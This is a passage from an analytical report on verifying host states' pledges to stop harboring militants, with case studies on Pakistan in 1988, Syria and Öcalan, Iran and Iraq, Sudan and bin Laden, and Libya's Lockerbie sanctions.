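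The violations almost certainly happened, so the lack of confirmed ones is better evidence about the mission's ability to confirm violations than about Pakistan's compliance. If 60 of the 76 reports concerned Pakistan's conduct, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of confirming a violation, the chance of at least one confirmation would have been 95 percent. The true chance per report was probably lower than 5 percent.

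### The Soviet withdrawal

The same officers did much better at verifying the Soviet withdrawal. According to a UN history of the mission, *Afghanistan / Pakistan*, Soviet representatives gave them a schedule and a map of the main garrisons and the routes out. The convoys crossed the border at two towns, and the rest of the troops flew out from a few airfields. The mission posted two officers at each town and two at the Shindand air base. It could not reach many of the garrisons because of the fighting, but it reported on 15 February 1989 that the withdrawal was complete.

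The Soviet withdrawal was easier to observe than Pakistan's supply of weapons, although the mission was legally free to move in both Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Soviet Union wanted other governments to see it leave, and its thousands of vehicles could use only a few roads. Pakistan wanted to hide its supplies, and porters could carry rifles over almost any pass.

Moscow and Kabul also lost their main leverage with the Soviet withdrawal, much as Washington later did when it withdrew under the Doha Agreement. Afghanistan had filed 2,132 complaints in the nine months before the last Soviet troops left. It filed another 3,606 in the next seven and a half months, about twice the earlier rate. Pakistan may have stepped up its help to the rebels, or Kabul may have become more worried and complained more readily. By early 1990 the Afghan government had counted about 8,420 serious violations by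 Pakistan, according to its letter to the United Nations. The mission closed on 15 March, after the signatories failed to agree on another extension.

The UN observer mission cost about $14 million, according to the United Nations' *Afghanistan/Pakistan* (1996). A bigger budget might have paid for night shifts at the crossings, but it could not have given either superpower a reason to punish Pakistan. At Istanbul in 2025, Pakistan and the Taliban agreed in principle on a monitoring mechanism. Any monitors sent under it would have had to watch the same border.

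### Syria gives up Öcalan

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) had been fighting the Turkish state since the 1980s, and its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, lived in Damascus. In 1998 Turkey massed troops on the Syrian border and demanded that President Hafez al-Assad expel Öcalan or face war, according to Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan’s high-profile exit from Syria*. Egypt's president mediated, and Öcalan left Syria in October.

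Turkish and Syrian officials then met for two days in the Turkish city of Adana and signed minutes on 20 October. Syria declares in the minutes, which appear in the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *We will carefully monitor the implementation by Syria of their commitments* (1998), that Öcalan is not in Syria "as of now" and that it will not let him in. It also declares that PKK camps are not operating and will stay closed, and that it has arrested many PKK members and given Turkey lists of them. Syria recognizes the PKK as a terrorist organization and promises to stop supplies of weapons and money to the group and to keep its members from traveling through Syria to other countries.

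The words "as of now" let Syria confirm that Öcalan was gone without admitting that it had sheltered him. Turkey accepted this wording after demanding more, including his extradition and a formal renunciation of Syria's earlier position. Similar wording might let the Taliban avoid an admission about the TTP's camps.

Turkey gained little formal power to check Syria's compliance. The minutes set up a direct telephone line between senior security officials, and each side was to post two special representatives to its diplomatic mission in the other country. Turkey also proposed a system for monitoring the measures and their effectiveness, but the Syrian delegation agreed only to refer the idea to Damascus and reply later. The published text gave no one a right to visit a camp. It also left a gap in Lebanon, where Syria then had troops and where PKK members could have gone without entering Syrian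 territory. The two sides agreed to take up the PKK with Lebanon only if the Lebanese government consented.

Turkey hardly needed inspectors to confirm that Öcalan had left Damascus. He surfaced in Europe, and his appearance in other countries was better proof than any search of the city could have been. Turkish agents captured him early in 1999, and Syria could no longer take him back once he was in a Turkish prison.

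The threat of war probably mattered more than anything in the minutes. Turkey ended its attached list of demands by reserving the right to self-defense if Syria did not stop at once. It also complained that Syria had ignored the same views when Turkey sent them in January 1996. In 1998, with an army on the border, Turkey got most of what it wanted within weeks, in what The Independent called a "surprise capitulation". Other things may have changed between 1996 and 1998, but the troops are the most obvious explanation.

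It is harder to say how long Syria kept its promises about the rest of the PKK. It seems to have kept them fairly well until the Syrian civil war began in 2011. The next year, government forces left much of the Kurdish north, and a party with close ties to the PKK took over there. If 2011 is the right end date, most of the pledge lasted about 13 years. In early 2019, Damascus said that reviving the Adana deal depended on Turkey withdrawing its troops from northwestern Syria and ending its support for rebels, according to Middle East Eye's *Syria says Turkey must pull troops, stop supporting rebels*.

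Turkey has since claimed that the deal entitles it to enter Syria. Arab News' *Will Turkey, Syria renegotiate Adana agreement?* (2019) put the permitted depth at 15 kilometers, while a 2025 Al Majalla report on talks between Turkey and Syria's post-Assad government put the existing limit at five. The published minutes contain no right of entry. The figures may come from an unpublished annex, but without the clause, outsiders cannot judge whether a Turkish incursion is within the agreement.

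### Iran's deadline for Iraq

Several Iranian Kurdish opposition parties have bases in Iraq's autonomous Kurdistan region, and some have been there since the 1980s. Iran calls them terrorists and has blamed them for unrest, including the mass protests of 2022. After Iranian missile and drone attacks on the region, the two countries' top security officials, Qasim al-Araji of Iraq and Ali Shamkhani of Iran, signed a security agreement in March 2023.

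Iraq agreed to disarm Iranian Kurdish opposition groups, move them away from the border and stop anyone from using its territory to attack Iran, according to The National's *Iran says Iraq has agreed to expel Iranian Kurdish opposition groups* (2026). The groups would hand over their heavy weapons, and their families would move to five camps elsewhere in the Kurdistan region, where the UN refugee agency would process asylum claims. An Iraqi official said the aim was to "turn them into civilians", according to The National's *Iraq triggers deal with Iran to curb Kurdish groups' activities in north* (2023).

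Iran first gave Iraq a deadline of 23 August and later moved it to 19 September, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 11, 2023*. The Iranian foreign ministry then said it would "under no circumstances" extend the new date, DW's *Iran, Iraq agree to disarm Kurdish militants* reported. In July, Iran's military chief had threatened to resume attacks if Iraq did not comply. As the deadline approached, Iran sent Revolutionary Guard forces to the border, although Iranian officials acknowledged that Iraq was meeting most of the terms.

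On the day of the deadline, an Iraqi committee announced that the groups' headquarters near the border had been "definitively evacuated", according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Iranian and Iraqi officials said Iraq had fulfilled its commitment to disarm and relocate the groups, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 19, 2023* (2023). Yet Iran Daily's *Armed groups begin withdrawing from Iraq-Iran border* (2023), citing Al Jazeera, reported that armed groups had only started to pull back that day. The reports may concern different sites, but the two governments could hardly have confirmed so quickly that several groups had disarmed.

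The Iraqi committee credited the evacuation to Baghdad, the Kurdistan regional government and a joint Iranian-Iraqi committee. It is unclear whether the joint committee's Iranian members visited the empty headquarters or only read reports about them. No UN team or third country is known to have inspected the sites.

Iran's confirmation is still stronger evidence than Iraq's, because Iran had more reason to find fault. But Iran may also have wanted a success to announce, or a way to avoid carrying out its threat.

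Iran could probably see for itself that the groups had left the border, since its drones can photograph a headquarters from the air, but disarmament was harder to observe. In September 2024 al-Araji said that Iraq had closed dozens of headquarters and transferred the groups' heavy weapons to the Peshmerga, the Kurdistan region's forces. But in October 2026 a spokesman for one group, the Kurdistan Freedom Party, said it would not surrender its weapons under any circumstances, according to Shafaq News' *Iranian Kurdish opposition rejects disarmament in Iraq*. The group evidently still had weapons three years after both governments had reported success.

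Reports conflict on what Iraq got in return. According to Arab News' *Iran says Iraq will expel exiled Kurdish opposition members*, the deal ended Iran's repeated bombardments until war broke out in late February 2026. The National reported that Iran had continued to strike the groups' camps but gave no dates, so it may have meant the attacks of 2026. If the pause lasted until then, partial compliance gave Iraq more than two years of relative quiet.

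### The expulsion that only Iran announced

On 22 February 2026 five of the groups formed an alliance to overthrow the Iranian government. A few days later American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a regional war, and Iran resumed deadly attacks on the groups, which reportedly planned to enter Iran with US backing. The Kurdistan region's president, Nechirvan Barzani, said that his forces had sealed the border and warned the groups not to attack Iran. He said they had acted "in a highly irresponsible manner".

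The relocation had done little to prepare for this. An adviser to the region's main ruling party told the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat that the 2023 deal had moved the groups more than 40 kilometers from the border. That distance makes raids harder but does not stop a group from planning a war.

On 19 October Iranian and Iraqi officials met in Baghdad with a delegation from the Kurdistan region. The next day Iran's ambassador announced that the two sides had agreed to expel the groups from the region or hand their members over to Iran. Iraq's account covered only outstanding problems and how to solve them. The Kurdish adviser said the Iranians had not raised expulsion. Iraqi security officials had told reporters earlier that Baghdad was refusing to expel the exiles because it feared for their lives.

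The Kurdistan Democratic Party of Iran, one of the groups, said nobody had officially told it to leave, according to VOA's *Iran steps up pressure on Kurdish opposition in Iraq*, which also noted that earlier agreements had not led to expulsion. As of late October, it was unclear whether Iraq had promised anything new. Outsiders cannot verify a pledge if the host has not confirmed that it exists. One advantage of the Adana minutes is that both sides signed them and Turkey published them at once.

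The Iranian announcement also left open where the groups would go. The Kurdistan Freedom Party said it was willing to leave Iraq and could move into the mountains of Iranian Kurdistan. That move would take the group out of Iraq but leave Iran with an armed opponent inside its own borders. An analyst quoted by VOA suggested resettlement abroad with international help, as happened with the Mujahedin-e Khalq, another Iranian opposition group. Outsiders could verify resettlement much more easily than a move into the mountains.

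### When a threat works

A threat gives a host state a reason to keep its pledge only if keeping it makes an attack less likely. Threats appear to have worked better than inspections in Syria, but Pakistan has bombed Afghanistan repeatedly since 2025, and the TTP is still there.

Let *L* be the harm an attack would do to the host, and *c* the cost to the host of keeping its pledge. Let *a* be the chance of an attack if it breaks the pledge, and *b* the chance if it keeps the pledge. A host that considers nothing else will keep the pledge when

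*c* < (*a* − *b*) × *L*

Verification matters because it widens the gap between *a* and *b*. Suppose *L* is 100 and *c* is 30. If the neighbor can usually tell whether the host has complied, *a* might be 0.8 and *b* 0.1. Compliance then saves the host 70, well above *c*. If the neighbor can hardly tell, *b* might be 0.7, and compliance saves only 10. Even an attack twice as destructive would raise that only to 20, still less than *c*.

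For Syria in 1998, *L* was a war with a much stronger neighbor, which would have been far worse than giving up Öcalan. Turkey could also see that he had gone, so Assad could expect Turkish troops to stand down. Because Turkey's target was a named and visible man, Syria could comply within days and prove it.

Pakistan was in nearly the opposite position in 1988. The Soviet army, the most dangerous on its border, was leaving on a fixed schedule, and the accords set no penalty for a breach, so *a* was hardly higher than *b*. Pakistan also had much to lose by complying, because Zia wanted a friendly government in Kabul and his ally, the United States, wanted the weapons to get through. More inspectors might have detected more violations without giving Pakistan a reason to stop.

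Iraq falls somewhere between the two. Baghdad gave up fairly little by moving the groups, and Iran could see the empty headquarters. Iraq would give up much more if it handed people over to a government that might execute them. Iran has attacked the groups since February 2026, even though Iraqi officials say Iraq carried out the 2023 agreement. These attacks raise *b* and leave Iraq with less to gain from going further. The Taliban are in a similar position if Pakistan bombs them after TTP attacks they tried to prevent, and their ties to the TTP make *c* higher still.

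Three cases are too few to separate these causes with much confidence, and governments probably make threats mostly where they expect success. Turkey's success was also limited. The PKK survived losing its leader and its Syrian camps, and for many years afterwards it fought Turkey from the mountains of northern Iraq, where Baghdad was too weak to remove it.

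## Sudan: expulsion, intelligence sharing and sanctions relief

Two years before Turkey massed an army on Syria's border to get one man out of Damascus, the UN Security Council tried and failed to get three men out of Sudan with much milder penalties. But Sudan did expel Osama bin Laden, and over the next quarter century it got one set of sanctions after another lifted, partly by cooperating with American intelligence agencies.

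### Three suspects

On 26 June 1995 gunmen tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The plotters came from the Islamic Group, an Egyptian militant organization. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2001 attacks, Sudan had sheltered them, and bin Laden, then living in Sudan, had helped them. Ethiopia asked Sudan to extradite three suspects. On 31 January 1996 the Security Council unanimously backed the request in resolution 1044, as the United Nations' *Security Council Calls on Sudan to Extradite Suspects in Attempted Assassination* (1996) records. The resolution also called on Sudan to stop supporting and sheltering terrorists.

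Sudan did not hand anyone over, and on 26 April the Council turned its requests into binding demands in resolution 1054. China and Russia abstained. From 10 May, all states had to cut the number and rank of staff at Sudanese embassies and restrict visits by Sudanese officials and soldiers. The sanctions would last until the Council determined that Sudan had complied. Ethiopia had wanted an arms embargo and a ban on Sudan Airways' international flights.

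The first demand, a handover, was easy for outsiders to check, but the second was much vaguer. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, objected that nobody could measure compliance with such demands and that the sanctions could therefore last indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Sudan Act to Extradite Suspects in Assassination Attempt* (1996).

Uganda accused Sudan of supporting the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that raided northern Uganda, and proposed more concrete measures. It asked Sudan to disarm the rebels and confine them in camps that outsiders could monitor, and suggested that their leaders could be confined too or resettled in another country. The Council included none of this in the resolution.

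The Secretary-General had already sent an envoy, who spent two weeks in February and March 1996 gathering information in six countries, including Sudan. All four of the neighbors he visited, Egypt, Eritrea, Ethiopia and Uganda, said that Sudan supported armed groups operating against them. They claimed to have conclusive evidence but, citing security, would not show it to him. Sudan complained that he had not met the suspects Ethiopia was holding, although much of the case rested on their statements. The envoy had little means of testing the governments' claims.

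### When the host says the men have gone

Sudan argued that it could not extradite the three suspects because they were not in the country. Its ambassador, Elfatih Erwa, made the case to the UN Security Council on 16 August 1996 (*3690th Meeting*, 1996). He said that one suspect had flown into Khartoum just after the attack and that Sudan had given Ethiopia his landing card, but that the man had fled during the month or so Ethiopia took to send its information. Another, Mustafa Hamza, had given a newspaper interview in Afghanistan, and the Afghan foreign minister had confirmed in writing that Hamza was there. Ethiopia had described the third only as Izat or Yasim, a married Egyptian aged 34 who lived in a certain quarter of Khartoum. Erwa said Sudan had searched the quarter and concluded that the man did not exist.

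Council members disagreed about what Sudan would have to do if this was true. In April, France had argued that Sudan had to try to extradite the men if they were on its territory, and that asking for more would be inappropriate. Germany and the United States answered that Sudan could not escape its duty by letting them leave. The American delegate also accused Sudan of smuggling them out. Britain thought that if Sudan had helped a suspect leave, it should provide evidence that would lead to his extradition from wherever he had gone.

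Britain's position seems the most sensible. A government that has just searched for a fugitive, or quietly put him on a plane, ought to have passenger lists, passport records or witnesses. Other governments can follow up such evidence, but they can do almost nothing with a bare statement that he is gone.

Hamza's interview was fairly good evidence that he had left Sudan, but it did not show when he left or who helped him. Egypt's delegate pointed out that more than a month before the April debate, a Sudanese newspaper had reported that the suspects would turn up in different countries and declare Sudan innocent. Hamza then did so. He had strong reason to protect a government that had sheltered him, so his claim that he had not been in Sudan for months deserved little weight.

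The Council had promised to judge compliance "on the basis of the facts established by the Secretary-General", but he established very few. In his July report, he repeated the Council's finding that Sudan was sheltering the three suspects and Sudan's claim that it could find no trace of two and did not know who the third was, without determining which account was correct.

In August the Council adopted resolution 1070, which provided for a worldwide ban on flights by Sudanese government and Sudan Airways aircraft. It delayed the ban for at least 90 days and asked for another report. A new envoy, the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, visited Sudan from 26 to 30 October and met the president and several ministers. By then the Sudanese account had changed, according to the United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général présenté en application de la résolution 1070 (1996)* (1996). Officials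 told Brahimi that one suspect was in Afghanistan, another had apparently gone to Kenya, and the third might have been killed. Ten weeks earlier Erwa had called one of the three fictitious. Sudan may have learned more in the meantime, but a government that changes its account this much should at least explain what it found.

Sudan also repeated an offer to admit a Security Council mission, which could travel anywhere and search any place that other governments suspected of being a training camp. The Council did not take it up. The offer was weak evidence of innocence, because a host that had already moved the men abroad would lose nothing by making it. Inspectors could also easily have missed three people in what was then Africa's largest country. But Sudan's neighbors claimed that it ran training camps, which are harder to move than people. If the neighbors had given the inspectors even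 a few locations in confidence, the Council would have learned something about the camps or about the quality of the neighbors' evidence.

The Secretary-General reported in November that the situation had not changed much and no government had written to him about whether Sudan was complying. The Council never brought the flight ban into force, largely because members worried about its effect on the supply of food and medicine.

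### Bin Laden leaves for Afghanistan

Bin Laden had moved to Sudan in 1991 under a bargain with Hassan al-Turabi, the leading Islamist in the ruling coalition. According to the 9/11 Commission, bin Laden built a road from Khartoum to Port Sudan and helped in the war against southern rebels, and in return Turabi let him use the country as a base for his businesses and for preparing attacks abroad.

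After the attempt on Mubarak's life, harboring bin Laden became a liability for Sudan. Sudan gave in to a Libyan demand and told him that the Libyans in his organization had to leave. In February 1996 Sudanese officials began asking the United States and other governments what would ease the pressure on them. They secretly offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him. The Saudis wanted him out of Sudan but had revoked his citizenship and refused to take him back. On 19 May 1996, nine days after the diplomatic sanctions began, he flew from Khartoum to Jalalabad in eastern Afghanistan on a leased aircraft, which refueled in the United Arab Emirates.

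Sudan reported this to the Council on 31 May without naming him. Its letter, summarized in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Security Council Resolution 1054 (1996)* (1996), said it had "requested and effected the departure of a foreign national" after some countries had raised questions about his links with terrorist groups. In October, officials named him to Brahimi. Sudan also asked a number of Egyptians, Palestinians and veterans of the Afghan war to leave, and it again required visas for foreigners after six years of admitting many Arabs and Africans without them.

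Other governments could confirm this expulsion without searching Sudan. Bin Laden flew through a third country to Afghanistan. The head of the CIA's new bin Laden unit considered the move lucky because the agency's officers had revived old Afghan sources during an earlier manhunt. By about 1998, the CIA was close to getting real-time information on his movements.

It was harder to know who had gone with him. Dozens of militants followed on later flights, but Sudan's visa policy had let people in without records, so it was also difficult to count those who stayed. In August, Erwa told the Council that no state had accused any of the people Sudan had expelled, which seems inconsistent with the letter of 31 May.

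The expulsion damaged al-Qaida. The Commission judged that bin Laden left Sudan significantly weakened, and that al-Qaida carried out no major operation of its own before 1998 largely because it had lost its base there. If he had stayed in Khartoum with his companies and bank accounts, he might have struck sooner.

In Afghanistan, however, bin Laden found a host that sanctions could hardly hurt. In April 1998 an American delegation asked the Taliban to expel him, and they answered that they did not know where he was. That summer the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, promised the Saudi intelligence chief that they would expel him, but Omar broke the promise. On 7 August al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The United States had encouraged Sudan to expel bin Laden without settling where he would go, and two years later it was asking a government it did not recognize to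 do the same.

The governments that wanted bin Laden out of Sudan could have asked for him to go to a country that would watch him. But the Saudis had refused to take him, and few other governments would have accepted him on that condition.

### The disputed offer

After the attacks of September 2001, people asked whether the United States could have taken custody of bin Laden in 1996. Erwa, a defense minister before he went to the UN, claimed that Sudan had offered to hand bin Laden over to the Americans. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* reports "no credible evidence" of such an offer. Timothy Carney, the US ambassador in Khartoum, had instructions only to press for expulsion. He had no legal basis to ask for more, because no American indictment of bin Laden existed until a New York grand jury issued one in June 1998.

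The best evidence for Erwa's account came from former President Bill Clinton. The Washington Times (2004) noted that in February 2002 he told a business audience on Long Island that Sudan had made the offer and he had refused it because there was no indictment. Clinton later told the Commission that he had misspoken and been repeating press stories.

Part of the dispute comes from treating different offers as one. Sudan offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia. The Mail & Guardian, citing US officials, reported that Washington and Khartoum secretly discussed a plan to seize him and that the Clinton administration dropped it. Those talks do not amount to a Sudanese offer that the United States rejected. A Vanity Fair article, reported by Dawn, claimed that Sudan repeatedly offered the United States intelligence about bin Laden in the 1990s and that American officials did not seriously consider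 it. That could be true even if Sudan never offered to hand him over to the United States.

The Commission's finding deserves the most weight because the Commission could question officials and read classified files, whereas most of the other parties had something to gain. Sudan wanted credit after 2001, and Clinton's officials did not want to be blamed for letting bin Laden go. Still, the Commission's failure to find credible evidence does not prove that nobody made the offer in conversation. A letter to the Council, like the one Sudan sent about the expulsion two weeks after it happened, would have settled most of the dispute.

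### American teams in Khartoum

In mid-2000 the United States and Sudan opened talks on terrorism, and American counterterrorism officers, including some from the CIA and the FBI, began working in Khartoum. This was a new way of checking Sudan's promises. The American teams could stay longer than the UN's envoys, who had spent days in the country and talked to ministers. They could also work with the Sudanese intelligence service and compare its information with what their own agencies already knew.

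The terms of their access do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether they could visit any site they chose or only those the Sudanese proposed. Accounts of later cooperation give some idea. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times reported that Sudan had detained suspects, let American agents question them, and passed on evidence from raids, including false passports. The CIA flew the head of Sudan's intelligence service, Salah Gosh, to Washington that April, while Sudan's government was fighting a war in Darfur that the United States had called genocide.

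Intelligence sharing of this kind can test a host's honesty if the other side withholds some of what it knows. Suppose the Americans had learned from their own sources of 20 foreign militants in Sudan, and asked the Sudanese for a full list without revealing those names. If Sudan left out a fifth of the militants, picked at random, its list would have about a 1 percent chance of including all 20 (0.8 to the 20th power). A complete match would therefore be strong evidence that the list was honest.

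But a host would hide the people it valued most rather than choose at random, and those people are likely to be well protected and unknown to foreign agencies. Sudan could pass the test by naming everyone the Americans were likely to know about. It could also give up foreigners who had become a burden and say nothing about its friends. The State Department's terrorism report for 2000 credited Sudan with several steps, including closing Turabi's international Islamist forum, but still described the country as a safe haven for associates of bin Laden and members of other groups.

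Another weakness of the arrangement was that American agencies had a reason to judge Sudan leniently. They wanted the information Gosh could give them, and unlike inspectors, who lose nothing by finding a breach, they could lose their access if they complained.

### How the UN sanctions ended

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council ended its sanctions on Sudan with resolution 1372. Fourteen members voted in favor and the United States abstained, in a meeting that lasted 15 minutes.

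The attacks probably helped get the sanctions lifted, but Sudan had already asked for this in June 2000, with the support of African, Arab and non-aligned states. Ethiopia, which had asked for the suspects, and Egypt, whose president they had tried to kill, wrote in support that same month, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Lifts Sanctions Against Sudan* (2001). Both countries were satisfied, or at least wanted better relations with Sudan more than they wanted the three men.

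Sudan had not handed over the suspects. The American delegate told the Council that they were no longer thought to be in Sudan, and that Sudan had not given the appropriate authorities information about them. Washington had thus come to accept much of what Erwa had said in 1996, at least about where the men were, but Sudan had still not provided the evidence Britain had asked for that year.

In 1996 the Council had decided that the diplomatic sanctions would stay until it determined that Sudan had complied. The 2001 resolution contains no such determination. In it, the Council only noted "the steps taken" to comply and welcomed Sudan's signature or ratification of conventions against terrorism. Anyone can check a ratification, but it shows very little about whom Sudan was still harboring. Ireland's delegate nevertheless said that Sudan had met the requirements, and Russia's delegate was also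 satisfied.

The United States abstained rather than vote for the resolution because of human rights abuses and the suffering of the Sudanese people. It did not oppose the resolution because Sudan had recently arrested extremists and was in serious talks with American officials about terrorism, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Statement on Sudan Sanctions* (2001). In effect, cooperation against other militants had replaced the handover. That may have been a good trade for the United States by 2001, when al-Qaida mattered far more than the three Egyptians. But it showed Sudan that it could outlast a specific demand by being useful in other ways.

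### The five-track plan

American sanctions remained, including a trade embargo imposed in 1997 and Sudan's place on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. In 2016 the Obama administration and Sudan agreed on a plan for lifting the embargo. Under the plan's five tracks, Sudan would stop its offensives in Darfur and the southern states of South Kordofan and Blue Nile, let aid workers reach people there, stop supporting rebels in South Sudan, help counter the Lord's Resistance Army, and cooperate against terrorism.

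On 13 January 2017, a week before he left office, President Obama signed an order that would revoke most of the embargo on 12 July if the Secretary of State reported that Sudan had sustained its progress. The Treasury allowed trade to resume within days. Sudan therefore had the benefit of trade during the review and could lose it by failing, which gave it more reason to comply than a promise of later relief. On 11 July President Trump extended the review by three months. The State Department announced on 6 October that Sudan had done enough, and the revocation took effect on 12 October.

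Some tracks were much easier to verify than others. In Darfur, a joint UN and African Union peacekeeping force could report on fighting, although Sudan often restricted its movements and the Security Council voted in June 2017 to shrink it. South Kordofan and Blue Nile had no such force. The administration cited a marked drop in government offensives and a series of unilateral ceasefires, while critics cited clashes in Darfur in May 2017, which Sudan blamed on rebels entering from Libya and South Sudan.

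Aid agencies could judge the access track from their own experience. Sudan eased its travel permit rules in December 2016, and agencies reached parts of Darfur they had not entered for years. But most rebel-held areas of the two southern states stayed closed, partly because the government and the rebels could not agree on a supply route.

The evidence on the South Sudan and terrorism tracks came mainly from intelligence agencies, and the public had to take their conclusion on trust. Uganda had complained to the Council in 1996 about Sudanese support for the LRA, whose raids were then killing scores of civilians at a time. By 2017 the group had perhaps a hundred fighters left, and the American and Ugandan forces hunting it were going home, so Sudan could satisfy the Americans on the LRA track while giving up almost nothing.

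Human Rights Watch objected that none of the five tracks concerned repression inside Sudan. The Enough Project, an American advocacy group, argued that Washington was giving up its main leverage over President Omar al-Bashir, the embargo, for temporary improvements. More than 50 members of the House of Representatives had asked Trump to delay the decision by a year. Supporters of sanctions relief answered that 20 years of embargo had not changed the government.

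The plan also lacked an independent judge. The US government negotiated it and then decided whether Sudan had passed, although a new administration was in office by the time of the decision. Sudan had to sustain "positive actions", a standard that set no number for attacks, permits or deliveries. Even so, the five-track plan was better designed than most bargains with host states. It had dates, it covered conduct that outsiders could partly see, and the extension in July showed that approval was not quite automatic.

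### A settlement and a new government

Sudan remained on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Talks on removing it began in late 2018, but mass protests soon followed, and in April 2019 the army overthrew Bashir. A civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, then led a transitional government alongside the generals.

In October 2020 Trump announced that he would take Sudan off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism once it paid $335 million to American victims of terrorism and their families. The money covered the 1998 embassy bombings, the 2000 attack on the warship USS Cole, and the 2008 murder of an American aid official in Khartoum. American courts had held Sudan liable for helping al-Qaida. Bin Laden had left Sudan more than two years before the embassy bombings, but expelling a harbored actor does not end a host's liability for the help it gave him earlier.

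The removal took effect on 14 December 2020, after the 45-day notice to Congress required by the six-month route described earlier. As with Syria in 2026, a change of leadership made the decision politically easier, but the administration used the six-month route, which relies on recent conduct.

The payment was the easiest part of this bargain to verify. Sudan put the money into an escrow account, from which the United States could collect once Congress had restored Sudan's immunity from most terrorism lawsuits. But the payment was for attacks in 1998 and 2000, and was not evidence of whom Sudan was sheltering in 2020. Sudan's agreement to normalize relations with Israel, which the White House announced the day Trump confirmed the payment, was not evidence of this either.

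Most of the criticism concerned money and politics. Families of people killed on 11 September 2001 feared losing their claims against Sudan, but Congress preserved those claims. Some embassy victims who were not American citizens at the time of the bombings objected to receiving much less than those who were. Many Sudanese thought it unfair that a poor country had to pay for Bashir's crimes just after overthrowing him, and others resented the link to Israel. Few people argued that Hamdok's government was supporting terrorists, and nothing suggests that it was. The assurance about the future was the weak part of the certification because it came from a government that did not control its own army.

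### The assurances since the war began

In October 2021 the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seized power and arrested Hamdok. In April 2023 war broke out between Burhan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that had shared power with him. The United States evacuated its embassy in Khartoum within days, which ended much of the daily contact that intelligence sharing depends on. The RSF has since taken almost all of Darfur, so an assurance from Burhan now covers only part of the country.

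Islamists from Bashir's time are also back. According to the Fair Observer commentary *The US Sanctions Sudan's Muslim Brotherhood* (2026), Burhan relies on Islamist brigades, recruiters and financiers, and Bashir's old party has become a major backer of Burhan behind the scenes. In September 2025 Washington sanctioned the best known of these brigades, the El Baraa Ibn Malik Brigade. In March 2026 it designated the wider movement, which it calls the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood, a terrorist organization. The State Department said that the movement had put more than 20,000 fighters into the war, many trained and supported by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the brigade had carried out mass executions of civilians, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Designates 'Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood a Global Terrorist Organisation', Citing Iran Links* (2026).

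Sudan's foreign ministry welcomed the designation, restated its "principled and firm position" against all terrorism, and called on Washington to list the RSF too. But the brigade fights beside the army, so the government was welcoming penalties on its own allies. Its press statement did not commit it to any action against them. If the government meant what it said, it could disband the brigade, arrest the commanders accused of executions, or at least stop supplying the brigade. Outsiders could observe some of these steps even in wartime.

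The American claims also warrant some caution. The United States and Israel had been bombing Iran since 28 February, so Washington had a reason to stress any Iranian links it could find. The United Arab Emirates, which backs the RSF, has long called the army's Islamist allies extremists who block peace, and observers widely saw the designation as a win for the Emirates, according to Semafor's *Washington designates Sudan militia foreign terrorist organization* (2026). The brigade's alliance with the army is well established, but the number of its men Iran has trained is much less certain.

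It is also unclear whether any of this breaks Sudan's 2020 assurance that it would not support international terrorism. Most of the American charges concern killings of Sudanese civilians inside Sudan, and the public charges do not include an attack on another country. Iranian training might matter more if the fighters later went abroad. The 2020 pledge was narrow, and a government can probably keep it while arming men who commit atrocities at home.

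Washington has so far sanctioned Sudan's Islamist movement and individual Sudanese figures without returning Sudan to the list of state sponsors of terrorism. At the end of June 2026 it warned the movement of further sanctions, a week after announcing new measures against people it held responsible for prolonging the war, according to allAfrica's *Washington Warns of Further U.S. Sanctions Against Sudan's Islamist Movement* (2026). There is a case for this restraint, since a new listing would make it harder for a future civilian government to get loans and trade, and Sudan's last civilian government spent much of its short time in office trying to get off the list. A listing would also punish Burhan's side for its allies while the RSF, which the United States has accused of genocide, has no such designation.

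## Libya: weapons inspected, terrorism pledges taken on trust

Like Sudan, Libya spent most of the 1990s under UN sanctions because it would not hand over men wanted for an attack abroad. In August 2003 it promised the Security Council that it would keep out of terrorism, and the Council accepted the promise without verifying it. In December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and foreign inspectors counted the equipment and sent much of it abroad. Libya mostly kept the weapons pledge, though it hid some chemical munitions. But Libyan officials were paying for a plot to kill Saudi Arabia's crown prince in the same year that their government promised to keep out of terrorism.

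### The Lockerbie demands

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. In September 1989 another destroyed a French airliner over Niger. Investigators linked both bombings to Libya, and in January 1992 the UN Security Council called on the Libyan government to cooperate with the investigations. It did not, so in March the Council banned arms sales and air travel. In November 1993 the Council added financial sanctions but exempted Libya's oil income.

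The Council wanted Libya to surrender the suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, pay compensation and disclose all it knew of the crime, according to a United Nations press release. Outsiders could easily verify the payment, as they later could Sudan's, but they could not verify that the disclosure was complete, because only Libya knew what information it had.

In April 1999 Libya delivered two suspects to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, which convicted one of them. The Council suspended the sanctions but did not yet end them.

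Libya supported outside groups as well as using its own agents. Hart and Kile's chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2005 yearbook, *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, notes that Libya was implicated in supporting the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group that attacked the Rome and Vienna airports in 1985. Libya reportedly expelled the group later, but in October 2004 the State Department still thought that Libya "may have some residual contacts with some of its former terrorist clients".

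### The letter of August 2003

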